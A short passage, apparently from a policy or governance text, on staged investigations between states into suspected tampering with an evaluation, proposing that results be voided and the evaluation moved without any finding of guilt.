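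Each step reveals more than the one before, so the states should settle only as much as they need to. The last step departs from Cankaya's aim because some investigations will not end in a clear attribution. For example, a passive interposer may leave no trace once removed. Voiding the result and moving the evaluation requires no finding of guilt, so an innocent host can accept both without admitting to an attack.
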